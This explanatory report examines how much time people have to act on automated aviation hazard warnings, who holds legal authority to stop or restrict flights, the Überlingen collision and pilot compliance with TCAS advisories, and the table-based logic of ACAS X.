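# Human intervention in machine-learning-supported aviation warnings: how much time operators have, and who may restrict activity

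## How the time in a warning is spent, and who can act on it

Aviation uses software to forecast hazards such as two aircraft on converging paths, a landing that the crew is about to abandon, lightning near an airport, a flock of birds on the approach, or airspace filling faster than its controllers can handle. Some of these programs apply fixed rules that engineers wrote. Others use machine learning, in which a computer works out the forecasting method from many past examples. In most cases the output is a message to a person. Pilots, air traffic controllers, airline dispatchers, airport managers, military commanders and regulators decide whether a flight stops, waits, turns or carries on. The forecast changes the outcome only if one of them has the authority to act and does so in time.

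A hypothetical case shows how an accurate prediction can fail to change what a flight does. An airliner is 40 seconds from touchdown when a display in the control tower shows a prediction that geese will cross the approach path. The tower controller, who clears aircraft and vehicles to use the runway, is talking to another aircraft and sees the message ten seconds later. She has no power to close the runway, and her airport's practice is to pass on bird warnings as information, so she radios a caution about birds near the threshold. The captain has heard the same caution on most of his landings that month. He continues the approach, and the aircraft flies through the flock.

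### From sensor to manoeuvre

A warning passes through several steps before an aircraft changes course. A sensor such as a radar or a lightning detector takes measurements, software turns them into a forecast, and a display shows the result. Somebody notices it, works out what it means and decides what to do. If that person is on the ground, they radio the decision to the cockpit. The pilot then moves the controls, and some seconds later a heavy aircraft begins to follow a different path. A patent specification published by the European Patent Office describes the middle steps for a controller's radar display, in which the alert appears, the controller picks an avoiding manoeuvre and instructs the pilots.

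The sensor and the software use up time before anybody could respond. Spirkovska, Roychoudhury and colleagues, in *Real Time Safety Monitoring*, a design for a hazard monitor from NASA's Ames Research Center, put the interval between surveillance updates at 1 to 12 seconds, depending on the method. If an aircraft starts an unexpected turn just after a 12-second sweep, the software has no evidence of the turn until the next one, and may need another sweep after that to tell a turn from a measurement error. Delays of this sort shorten the *lead time*, the time between the moment a warning is issued and the moment the hazard would strike. People then spend most of the rest. What remains is the *usable time*:

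usable time = lead time − (noticing + deciding + relaying + carrying out)

In an invented example, a conflict alert on a controller's display warns that two aircraft will come too close in 30 seconds if neither changes course. The controller needs 5 seconds to notice the alert and 5 to decide which aircraft to turn. The radio call and the pilot's reply take 6 seconds, and the pilot and aircraft need another 12 to turn far enough to matter. These steps take 28 seconds in total, which leaves 2. If two pilots transmitted at once and neither got through, the delay would use up those 2 seconds.

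Those figures are also averages, which make the system look more reliable than it is. Suppose that the total time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, another invented figure. About one alert in three would then take longer than 30 seconds to lead to a manoeuvre, although the average case succeeds. The usable time in those slower cases is negative, meaning that the warning was correct but came too late.

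Designers can work on each term of the formula separately. Sending a warning straight to the cockpit removes the need for a radio call, and a louder or better-placed alert may help the crew notice it a few seconds sooner, but no display shortens the time an airliner needs to start climbing. Designers can also make the warning come earlier. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's partnership for air traffic research, says that ground-based safety nets (last-resort alarms for when normal procedures have failed) give up to two minutes' warning. Subtracting the same 28 seconds of human and mechanical delay would leave 92 seconds. Two minutes is the upper limit, though, and a late turn by one of the aircraft can leave very little warning.

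Investigators can time these stages in real incidents. For *PASS Final report*, a study of conflict alerts for the European air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL, Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud (2010) collected occurrences from the French, Swiss and German air traffic services and from public sources in five other countries. They examined the time from the start of the alert to the loss of separation, from the alert to the controller's first avoiding instruction, and from that instruction to the start of the pilot's response. They then built models of controllers and pilots into their simulations. An assessment that leaves out those models and checks only whether the alert came before the conflict would count alerts as successful even when controllers and pilots had too little time to act on them.

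How much warning time is enough depends on the job. Spirkovska and colleagues define "real time" as in time for the user's task. Planners at the US national command centre for air traffic use demand forecasts in blocks of about 15 minutes and revise their decisions perhaps once an hour. A controller separating aircraft may revise a decision at every surveillance update. A 20-minute lead time is therefore ample for the controller but tight for the planner, who has to hold aircraft on the ground at several airports before the delay has any effect.

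Spirkovska and colleagues also argue that people fail more often at obtaining and interpreting information about a hazard than at choosing what to do once they understand it. If so, better forecasts and displays would prevent most of these failures. They propose such a display, but they base the claim on earlier research rather than their own test. The case of the geese fits the claim poorly because the controller and the captain both knew about the birds.

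### Fixed rules, learned models and rare hazards

A fixed rule for conflict alerts might trigger a warning if two aircraft, at their present speeds and headings, will pass within 3 nautical miles and 800 feet of each other in the next 90 seconds (the numbers are invented). An engineer can read the rule, work out by hand why it fired and change one number if it fires too often. EUROCONTROL publishes guidelines with minimum requirements for short-term conflict alerts and a worked specification of how to build one.

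Developers train a learned model on examples instead of writing a rule for it. They might assemble a hundred thousand past approaches, each labelled with whether the crew landed or made a *go-around* (abandoned the landing and climbed away for another attempt). A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The model then produces a score for each new approach, which the developers may calibrate so that it behaves like a probability. Someone still has to choose the score at which the display lights up, just as someone chose the 90 seconds in the fixed rule, but the reasons behind any one score are much harder to recover.

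Unlike a rule about distance and speed, a learned model also depends on the examples it was trained on. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) warns that a model developed for one airport may not stay effective at another, and that models can degrade as procedures, aircraft and reporting habits change. It suggests that models should show a confidence level, indicate when they have no reliable answer, and let users accept, modify or reject a recommendation. It reports the views of about 240 aviation professionals at a forum in Brussels, which are good evidence of practitioners' concerns but not of how often these failures occur.

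Some learned systems search flight records for anything unusual rather than forecasting a named hazard. In *A Future In-time Aviation Safety Management System (IASMS) Perspective*, Ellis, Prinzel and colleagues point out that these findings are only statistically abnormal, so an expert has to pick out the few that bear on safety. They describe a method that selects the most informative cases for the expert to label, and that needed 70% fewer labels than manual review for comparable accuracy. This saves time in the analysis after the flight. Ellis and colleagues also report that people struggle to understand "black box" methods and may come to trust them too much, which matters more to a controller with 5 seconds to decide than to an analyst with a week.

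Two measures of a warning system are *precision*, the share of its warnings that turn out to be right, and *recall*, the share of real hazards that it warned of. Developers can usually raise one at the expense of the other by changing the threshold for a warning. For example, a display that lights up at every approach has perfect recall but very low precision.

Rare hazards make precision hard to achieve even for an accurate model. Suppose that 3 flights in 1,000 face a hazard, and that a model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 1,000 flights it gives 2.7 correct warnings on average. It also gives 9.97 false alarms, because 1% of the 997 safe flights is a larger number than 90% of the 3 dangerous ones. Precision is 2.7 divided by 12.67, or about 21%. In general,

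precision = (recall × hazard rate) ÷ [(recall × hazard rate) + (false-flag rate × (1 − hazard rate))]

In the original example, a developer can truthfully report that the model classifies about 99% of flights correctly, even though four in five of the warnings a controller receives are wrong. If the hazard were ten times rarer, fewer than 3 in 100 warnings would be right. At the original hazard rate, cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of correct warnings to 73%.

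Recall is hard to measure for rare events because there are few past incidents to test a model on. A model that caught 18 of 20 past incidents has an observed recall of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 68% to 99%.

Human intervention makes both measures harder to interpret. When a controller turns an aircraft after a conflict alert and nothing happens, the record looks the same as a false alarm. Aveneau and colleagues dealt with this by defining the severity of a conflict as the loss of separation that would have followed had nobody intervened, which they could compute in simulation. They also found that the meanings of "genuine", "missed" and "nuisance" alerts depend on what an air traffic service wants the alert to do. A service that reserves the alert for potentially major infringements gets fewer alerts in minor conflicts, while one that wants a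 warning of every infringement accepts some alerts where no infringement would have followed. Precision figures from services with different aims are therefore not comparable.

An earlier warning gives its recipient more time, but if it is based on the same data it is usually less certain, which gives the recipient less reason to act. Errors in a forecast path grow the further ahead the software predicts. If the software has an aircraft's speed over the ground wrong by 10 knots, perhaps because the wind has changed, its predicted position is off by about 150 metres after 30 seconds and by more than 3 nautical miles after 20 minutes. Radar controllers commonly keep aircraft at the same level 3 to 5 nautical miles apart, so the 20-minute error is large enough to create a false conflict on the screen or hide a real one. People add to the uncertainty, because in 20 minutes a pilot may change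 level and a controller may solve the problem as part of ordinary work, before anybody needs a warning. Some hazards do become clear early, such as a volcanic ash cloud, which moves slowly.

### When acting is worth the cost

A low precision does not by itself make a warning useless. Meteorologists have a simple test for this, the cost-loss rule. Let *C* be the cost of acting, which somebody pays whether or not the hazard was real, *L* the loss if the hazard strikes, and *p* the probability that it will. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average and acting costs *C*. So it pays to act when

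*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Suppose, with invented figures, that holding a flight for an hour costs €3,000 and the hazard would cost €100,000. Holding the flight then saves money on average if the probability of the hazard is above 3%. A precision of 21% is well above that threshold, so a dispatcher who ignored such warnings because most of them are false would lose money over a year.

The rule assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. In aviation it often doesn't, usually because there is too little time. If acting prevents only a fraction *e* of the loss, the condition becomes *p* > *C* ÷ (*eL*). Suppose the order to hold reaches the flight so late that it succeeds in only one case out of ten. Then *e* is 0.1, the threshold rises from 3% to 30%, and the same warning, still right 21% of the time, no longer justifies holding the flight. When usable time falls below zero, *e* is close to zero and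 no probability justifies acting. A late warning therefore has to be more certain than a prompt one to justify the same response.

Acting can be dangerous as well as expensive, since an aircraft that climbs away from one conflict may climb into another, and *C* should include that risk. The person deciding also rarely bears both *C* and *L*. An airline pays for the fuel and missed connections within hours, while passengers, other operators and people on the ground bear much of the loss from a collision. *L* is so large for a collision that the threshold for acting falls almost to zero, and crews who followed the rule literally would react to the slightest sign of a conflict. They hold back because each false alarm takes attention from the rest of the traffic, and a long run of them may teach people to respond slowly.

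### Who may refuse, delay or close

Aviation law divides the decision among several people, whereas the cost-loss rule assumes one decision-maker who is free to choose any action. Some people may *refuse* to operate or continue a particular flight. Some may *delay* flights that others want to operate, by holding or rerouting them. A few may *close* a runway, an airport or a piece of airspace to everybody. A warning that requires a closure is of limited use to someone who can only refuse a flight.

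The pilot in command, the captain legally in charge of a flight, has nearly complete power over that aircraft but no say over any other. *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the eCFR, the US government's online text of federal regulations, makes the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may depart from any rule in that part of the code as far as the emergency requires. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, may ask for a written report afterwards. A captain can therefore reject a take-off or abandon a landing with or without a warning.

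Controllers can direct everyone on their frequency. The eCFR's *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* allows a pilot to deviate from a clearance only with an amended clearance, in an emergency, or in response to a *resolution advisory*, a climb or descend instruction from the onboard collision avoidance system. The section names no other software output. Every other warning, however accurate, reaches the pilot as information or as an instruction from a human controller.

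Controllers have little power over whether a runway is open. *Section 3. Airport Conditions*, part of the FAA's handbook for controllers, directs them to report any unsafe condition they learn of on a landing area to the airport manager or, at a military field, to the military operations office. If they cannot reach the airport's management, they publish a notice to pilots. When a pilot asks to use a closed runway, the controller says that it is closed and, if the pilot persists, that the controller cannot issue a clearance. If the pilot still insists and other traffic would not be adversely affected, the controller says that the operation will be at the pilot's own risk. An older edition of the handbook notes: "Legally, only the airport management/military operations office can close a runway." An FAA notice on operations at closed runways applies the same principle to opening one.

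Tower staff have some power to restrict activity. The tower supervisor or controller-in-charge has final authority over which runway is in use, as the FAA (2022) clarified, and must put tailwind and crosswind ahead of delay and noise. At airports with more than one runway, moving traffic to a different one can achieve much of what a closure would. Controllers may also close the airport on the operator's behalf after a crash or during a serious emergency, according to AVweb's *Closure Conundrums*, written by a controller.

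An airport operator's power to restrict activity usually comes from local law. Sierra County's *9.24.270 Airport closure* directs the airport manager to close all or part of the airport whenever he determines that operations would be hazardous because of weather, obstacles, fire or an accident. The manager alone makes that judgement, but the closure is in effect only while a letter X, with arms at least 20 feet long, lies at each end of the closed runway. Somebody has to fetch the markers and drive them out, and if a warning comes only a few minutes ahead, this alone may take all the time in the formula's "carrying out" term.

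At US airlines, either the pilot or the aircraft dispatcher can stop a flight before departure. The dispatcher works in the airline's operations centre, planning flights and following their progress. Scheduled flights cannot normally start without a dispatcher's specific authorisation, under the eCFR's *Subpart U—Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*. The eCFR's *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release* requires the pilot and dispatcher to sign the release only if both believe that the flight is safe. Section 121.533, in the eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations*, makes the two jointly responsible for planning, delay and release, and makes the dispatcher responsible for cancelling or replanning a flight that either of them considers unsafe.

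In flight, authority shifts towards the pilot. Section 121.627 forbids the pilot to continue towards the destination if either the pilot or the dispatcher thinks the flight cannot be completed safely, unless the pilot considers that there is no safer procedure. Continuing is then treated as an emergency. When an airborne emergency calls for an immediate decision by the dispatcher, section 121.557 requires the dispatcher to advise the pilot, find out the pilot's decision and have it recorded. The dispatcher may act alone only if the pilot cannot be reached. A dispatcher with a better forecast than the crew therefore still has to contact the pilot and persuade them to act on it.

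Whether a forecast triggers a duty under these rules depends on their wording. Section 121.551 obliges an airline to restrict or suspend operations when it "knows of conditions" that are a hazard. On a plain reading, a 21% chance of a hazard is not knowledge of one. Section 121.629, on icing, requires less certainty: it bars a flight when the pilot or dispatcher believes that dangerous icing is "expected". Section 121.613 gives forecasts direct legal force. For flights under instrument rules, with some exceptions, nobody may release an aircraft unless appropriate weather reports or forecasts indicate conditions at or above the permitted minimum at the time of arrival. A forecast below that minimum therefore prevents release without anyone having to be persuaded. Most machine-learning warnings are advisories with no such provision behind them, so their recipients are free to reject them.

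Traffic managers, who plan flows of aircraft but do not separate individual ones, are responsible for delaying many flights at once. FAA's *Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities* gives the Air Traffic Control System Command Center final approval over every traffic restriction that affects more than one facility. Local units may still adjust traffic inside their own area, for instance by increasing the spacing between aircraft moving from one sector to the next. The most drastic measure is the ground stop, which keeps all aircraft meeting some criterion on the ground, such as every departure for San Francisco. Under the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014), a ground stop overrides all other traffic measures, and no aircraft may leave without the approval of whoever ordered it. A local traffic manager convinced by a forecast may therefore need a second approval before delaying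 a departure two states away. If the forecast arrives after a ground stop has begun, the manager cannot release an aircraft early without the consent of whoever ordered the stop.

Military authorities control their own runways and can withhold airspace. When forecast weather threatens to push civil aircraft into an active military area, the FAA requires a conference call that includes the agency using or scheduling the area. Unless that agency clearly agrees to make the area available, civil planners must not count on it and must impose restrictions that keep aircraft out. Neither requirement applies where the civil facility can recall the airspace instantly. Otherwise, the military side decides whether civil aircraft can take the shortest route around the storm, even if the civil side has the better forecast.

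Regulators have the widest powers and normally the slowest procedures. The FAA can change routes and operating rules for everyone, and section 91.137 of the federal regulations lets it temporarily restrict flight over a disaster or hazard area. Federal law also allows emergency safety orders that take effect immediately, so a regulator could in principle act within hours of a warning. More often, the evidence builds up over years, and there is no set point at which the regulator has to decide.

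European law distributes the powers in much the same way, but differs greatly on the role of airline dispatchers. The Standardised European Rules of the Air, Regulation 923/2012, also give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft and require pilots of controlled flights to follow their clearances, with exceptions for emergencies and resolution advisories. Regulation 965/2012, on air operations, makes the operator responsible for controlling its flights but does not make a dispatcher jointly responsible with the captain. European airlines employ dispatchers, but the weight of a dispatcher's objection depends mainly on company procedure. A dispatcher who receives a warning in Chicago therefore has a statutory veto that a dispatcher in Frankfurt may lack.

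EUROCONTROL, as Network Manager, allocates departure slots when a national air traffic service needs to limit demand. Regulation 139/2014 makes the aerodrome operator responsible for the safe operation of the aerodrome. Under Regulation 2150/2005, civil and military authorities share airspace through joint planning, from long-term policy to use on the day, and each state keeps sovereignty over its own airspace. National authorities share oversight with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, and Regulation 2018/1139 lets a member state react immediately to a serious safety problem. All these powers belong to people and organisations, whatever software produced the warning. The rules written specifically for artificial intelligence govern the system and its supervision.

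## Mid-air collision avoidance: when the pilot must follow the machine and not the controller

Airline pilots in most of the world must obey the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) when it tells them to climb or descend, even if a controller is telling them to do the opposite. TCAS II is an onboard computer that warns the crew of converging traffic and issues these instructions if the danger grows. It applies fixed rules and uses no machine learning. It still provides some of the best evidence on how people respond to a warning that gives them half a minute and that they are legally required to follow, because airliners have carried it for decades and ground radar can record what their pilots do.

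### From radio reply to climb instruction

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically when another radio interrogates it. TCAS II interrogates the transponders of other aircraft. It works out each aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply, finds its bearing with a directional antenna, and gets its altitude from the reply itself. TCAS II needs no ground equipment, but it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

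Every second, the computer recalculates how long each nearby aircraft will take to reach its closest point. In the simplest case,

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

Before the 2002 collision over Überlingen, for example, two airliners 9.94 nautical miles apart were closing at 0.203 nautical miles a second, which left them 49 seconds. Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU) describes the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

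Above 20,000 feet, TCAS II issues a *traffic advisory* when the estimated time to closest approach falls to 48 seconds. A voice calls "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft turns yellow on the display. The crew should look for it and prepare to manoeuvre, but not manoeuvre yet. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft are still going to pass too close in height, TCAS II issues a *resolution advisory*. A voice calls "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", and an instrument shows the required vertical speed in green. The thresholds are shorter at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly more slowly and closer together. They are 40 and 25 seconds between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, and 25 and 15 seconds in the lowest band with resolution advisories, which starts at about 1,000 feet.

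To choose a direction, the computer projects both a climb and a descent and checks which would leave enough vertical distance (the target is 300 to 700 feet, according to FAA training slides). If both would leave enough, it gives priority to the one that does not take the aircraft through the other's altitude. It issues no advisory if the two aircraft will pass far enough apart sideways. When both aircraft have TCAS II, their computers exchange messages and pick opposite directions without involving either crew.

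The design assumes that the pilot starts to respond within 5 seconds, accelerating up or down at a quarter of g until the aircraft climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute. In the EUROCONTROL study *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) calculate that an aircraft in level flight needs another 3.1 seconds to reach that rate. That leaves about 27 of the original 35 seconds for climbing or descending at 25 feet a second, enough for each aircraft to move roughly 700 feet. Each extra second of delay reduces that distance by 25 feet. If the first advisory is not working, TCAS II can instruct the pilot to increase the rate to 2,500 feet a minute or reverse direction.

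### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots on board was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Late in the evening they converged at 36,000 feet over the north shore of Lake Constance, in German airspace managed by Zurich air traffic control. Both aircraft had working TCAS II.

At Zurich, technicians were modifying the control centre's computers. The work had disabled the visual conflict alert on the controllers' screens, though an audible alert still worked, and had cut the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. One controller was on duty while his colleague rested, which management had tolerated for years. He was moving between two workstations with different radio frequencies because a delayed Airbus needed guidance into Friedrichshafen.

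The neighbouring centre at Karlsruhe had a conflict alert of its own. The BFU reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders, radar and radio recordings:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | Karlsruhe's conflict alert goes off |
| 116 to 47 | Karlsruhe controllers try eleven times to telephone Zurich |
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet; the call lasts almost 8 seconds |
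| 36 | TCAS II tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev pilot pushes the control column forward at the same moment |
| 34 | The Boeing pilot switches off the autopilot and starts down |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the climb advisory; the instructor in command answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 32 | The audible conflict alert sounds at Zurich, and nobody in the room hears it |
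| 29 | The controller repeats the descent instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS II tells the Boeing to increase its descent |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio; the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS II tells the Tupolev to increase its climb; the copilot points this out too |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

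The Karlsruhe controllers had more than three times as much notice as the resolution advisory gave the pilots, but they had no authority over either aircraft. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, and they could not reach him.

In the Tupolev, the pilot flying hesitated. Six seconds after the climb advisory, he pulled the column back, and the descent stopped steepening. Then the controller repeated the instruction to descend, and he pushed the column forward again. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

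The controller's instruction came too late to preserve the required separation, which the BFU lists among the immediate causes, but it probably still left time to prevent a collision. The Tupolev lost about 1,100 feet before the impact, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the two would have missed each other by roughly that distance. The advisories would have worked too, because even if the Tupolev had held its altitude, the Boeing's initial rate of descent would have taken it some 700 feet below. These rough calculations from the recorded figures suggest that either instruction would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had acted on the same plan.

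The rules of the time did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory in one document but preserved the pilot's "best judgement and full authority" in another. The Tupolev's flight manual described visual lookout and controllers' instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing operator's manual prohibited manoeuvring against an advisory, and both Boeing pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The BFU listed the contradictions in the rules among the systemic causes.

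### The rule since then

ICAO afterwards gave the advisory priority over the controller's instructions. A crew must follow it at once, even if the two conflict, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The exception is an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, for instance by stalling it. The European rules of the air impose the same duty. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for working pilots, says this priority was not new for American crews. The US regulation on clearances, however, only permits crews to deviate from a clearance in response to an advisory. The word "advisory" is therefore misleading for most airline crews, who are not free to reject one.

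Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller may not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller may still tell the pilot about other traffic, but is not responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre until the crew has returned to its clearance or accepted a new one.

Most of these restrictions on controllers were already in ICAO's procedures in 2002, but they made no difference at Überlingen because they depended on a report from the pilot. The Tupolev crew never made one, and the Boeing crew made theirs 16 seconds after the controller had repeated his instruction. TCAS II could send its advisories to the ground automatically, but nobody had yet activated that function. A controller today can still issue a contrary instruction in the seconds before the crew reports, but the crew now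 has a clear duty to disregard it.

Engineers also changed the software. Both aircraft at Überlingen carried version 7.0, which sometimes failed to reverse an advisory when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, as *TCAS II version 7.1* explains. This could happen when one crew followed a controller instead of its advisory, and the Überlingen aircraft were in that position 8 seconds before impact. Version 7.1, which European airspace now requires, improves the reversal logic. It also replaces "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". Some pilots had responded to the earlier wording by climbing or descending faster.

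### How often pilots comply

Michalski and Drozdowski used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours, to test whether pilots complied with advisories. They found 1,256 first advisories, about one for every 7,000 flight hours, and examined the 1,176 that lasted at least 8 seconds. Some types of advisory could not be scored. By the industry's standard method, pilots had followed 38% of the rest after 8 seconds, responded too weakly to 24% and too strongly to 5%, and flown in the opposite direction in the remaining 34%. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal by the international federations of controllers and pilots, repeated the 34% figure and called the trend alarming.

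The 34% figure is probably far too high. About two-thirds of the advisories told crews to level off, and the standard method counts a climbing aircraft's response as "opposite" if it is still climbing after 8 seconds. The design allows pilots 5 seconds to react, which leaves 3 seconds to reduce the climb. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,500 feet a minute and its pilot responds exactly as the design assumes, it will still be climbing at about 1,050 feet a minute when the 8 seconds are up. It levels off 2 seconds later, but the method has already scored the correct response as the most dangerous kind of error.

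Michalski and Drozdowski saw the problem and devised a second method that allows for reaction time and acceleration. Under this method, pilots followed 55% of advisories after 8 seconds, responded weakly to 31% and did not respond to 9%. Only 1% of responses were in the opposite direction. The researchers want data from the aircraft before choosing between the methods, but the second is more plausible on this point.

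Under both methods, pilots often failed to follow climb and descend advisories, the types at issue over Überlingen. Even by the more generous method, they followed only about a third of the 270 issued, and in 23% of cases they did not measurably respond. The consequences of not following an advisory are harder to measure because few encounters were close. In the close ones, four aircraft whose pilots followed a descend advisory passed the other aircraft at an average vertical distance of 407 feet, compared with an average of 60 feet for two whose pilots did the opposite.

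An earlier EUROCONTROL study of more than 800 flights, reported by Fortune (2015), found wrong responses to about 25% of warnings and 36% of follow-up warnings. The two studies scored responses differently, so comparing them cannot establish whether pilots have improved. Compliance figures also leave out aircraft that could not have received a resolution advisory. In two weeks of airline traffic, Michalski and Drozdowski found that the system was set to traffic advisories only on 0.6% of flights and was broken, switched off or absent on another 1.4%.

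Radar cannot show why a crew did not comply. Pilots who had no valid reason most often say they could see the other aircraft. That is a poor reason to ignore an advisory, because they may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and at night they can easily misjudge a difference of a few hundred feet. It also doesn't explain every case. Above 29,000 feet, where aircraft close faster and crews are less likely to see each other in time, 72% of responses to climb advisories were too weak under the standard method. When advised to level off, some crews apparently continue to the altitude the controller assigned because they know they will level off there anyway.

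Gaps in training are another likely cause. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots train for advisories that cross the other aircraft's altitude only about 30% of the time, and about 5% of those involved in a failure to follow an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports that pilots complied fully in 68% of simulator runs but were in compliance for an average of 96.6% of an advisory's duration, so many lapses must have been brief. A training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

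Manufacturers can also automate the manoeuvre. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS II to the autopilot and flight guidance so that crews follow advisories more accurately, and another that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace. However, Pritchett and Fleming found that automatic response greatly reduced compliance when the advisory was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude, even though it raised the share of runs with full compliance.

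### ACAS X: a computed table instead of written rules

ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS II, replaces much of the hand-written logic with a table of scores that a computer works out before the system flies. Its designers describe an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each step depends partly on a choice and partly on chance. A simplified vertical version would define the *state* by the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time left before they come too close horizontally, and any advisory already in force. For each advisory, the model gives probabilities for what happens in the next second, including the chance that the pilot responds late.

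The designers then attach a very large penalty to a near collision and small ones to alerting the crew or changing an advisory. Working backwards from the moment of closest approach, the computer calculates a score for every advisory in every state:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the score for issuing advisory a in state s. R is the immediate penalty, written as a negative number, and P is the probability that state s′ follows. The last term is the best score in that next state. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state, looks up the score for each option, including giving no advisory, and selects the option with the highest score.

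Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system loses 1,000 points for a near collision and 10 for an alert. If silence now leaves a 0.5% chance of a near collision, allowing for a possible alert later, its expected score is −5. An alert that cuts the chance to 0.1% scores −11, so the system waits. A few seconds later, the chances are 3% without an alert and 0.5% with one. Silence now scores −30 and an alert −15, so the system alerts the crew. This is the cost-loss rule again, except that the designers set the penalty for a false alarm in advance, instead of the pilot weighing it at the time.

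Nobody trains the table on examples, so it is not machine learning. People specify the model and the penalties, and a computer solves the equation. The same inputs always produce the same table, which does not change in service. An engineer can look up what the system will do in any listed state, although a single score among millions explains much less than a written rule.

Machine learning is used when the lookup table is too big. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that its horizontal tables alone take up several gigabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), researchers trained neural networks on the table's entries until the networks gave nearly the same scores. In simulation, the networks performed as well as the original table.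 *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that this compression reduced storage by a factor of 1,000.

A neural network that matches the table almost exactly can still differ from it where an error is dangerous. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) warns that an incorrect advisory could steer a pilot towards the other aircraft. The open-source networks it examines are proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes of ACAS X. The work on binary decision diagrams, which store the table as branching yes-or-no tests, aims to save space without using a neural network.

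Standards bodies published specifications for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in 2018 and for ACAS Xu in 2020. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* still describes ACAS Xa as "meant as" a drop-in replacement for TCAS II. European airspace rules require TCAS II version 7.1, so airlines that already have it are under no pressure to switch to ACAS Xa. It is unclear how many airliners have switched.

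### Whether 35 seconds justifies the rule

Pilots have so little time to act on a collision warning that somebody must settle beforehand whether they follow the machine or the controller. At Überlingen, the Tupolev crew spent part of its 36 seconds discussing whom to obey, and the controller's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, while TCAS II recalculated every second. This shortage of time is the usual argument for taking discretion away from pilots, but it doesn't establish that the machine should have priority, since a rule to always follow the controller would save just as much discussion.

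Coordination is the better reason to follow the machine. Two TCAS II computers can agree on opposite manoeuvres almost instantly, which two crews and a controller cannot do by voice. A pilot who overrides an advisory also breaks the assumption behind the other aircraft's advisory. This reason is weaker when only one aircraft receives an advisory, as in 84% of the encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski recorded, although that aircraft still benefits from the faster updates.

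The most common objection to making pilots follow every advisory is that many are nuisance alerts. Typically, a level-off advisory goes to an aircraft that is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude, with another aircraft 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. Both crews are following their clearances and would usually have been safe without the alert. Pilots who ignore several of these and come to no harm may learn to distrust the rest. But levelling off slightly early does little harm, while a crew that fails to stop at its assigned altitude could cause a collision. A high share of false alarms is therefore a good reason to improve the alerts, as ACAS X is meant to do, but a weak reason to let pilots choose which to follow. The objection would be stronger if advisories often pushed aircraft towards a third one, but Michalski and Drozdowski found no encounter with more than one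 threat.

The rule is hardest to justify by lack of time alone near the ground, where warning times are shortest but the decision returns to people. TCAS II gives no descend advisories below about 1,100 feet above the surface and no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, where there is little room to escape and aircraft routinely fly close together. The decision was therefore left to people in the 2025 collision near Washington, which happened at about 300 feet. Some crews also keep the decision for themselves higher up by switching to traffic advisories only during parallel approaches, when they can see the neighbouring aircraft and expect unwanted alerts. Crews can easily overlook the setting afterwards because the display still shows traffic, and Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of the longer flights they found in this mode occurred because the crew selected the wrong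 setting.

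## Runway collision alerts: warning the tower or warning the cockpit

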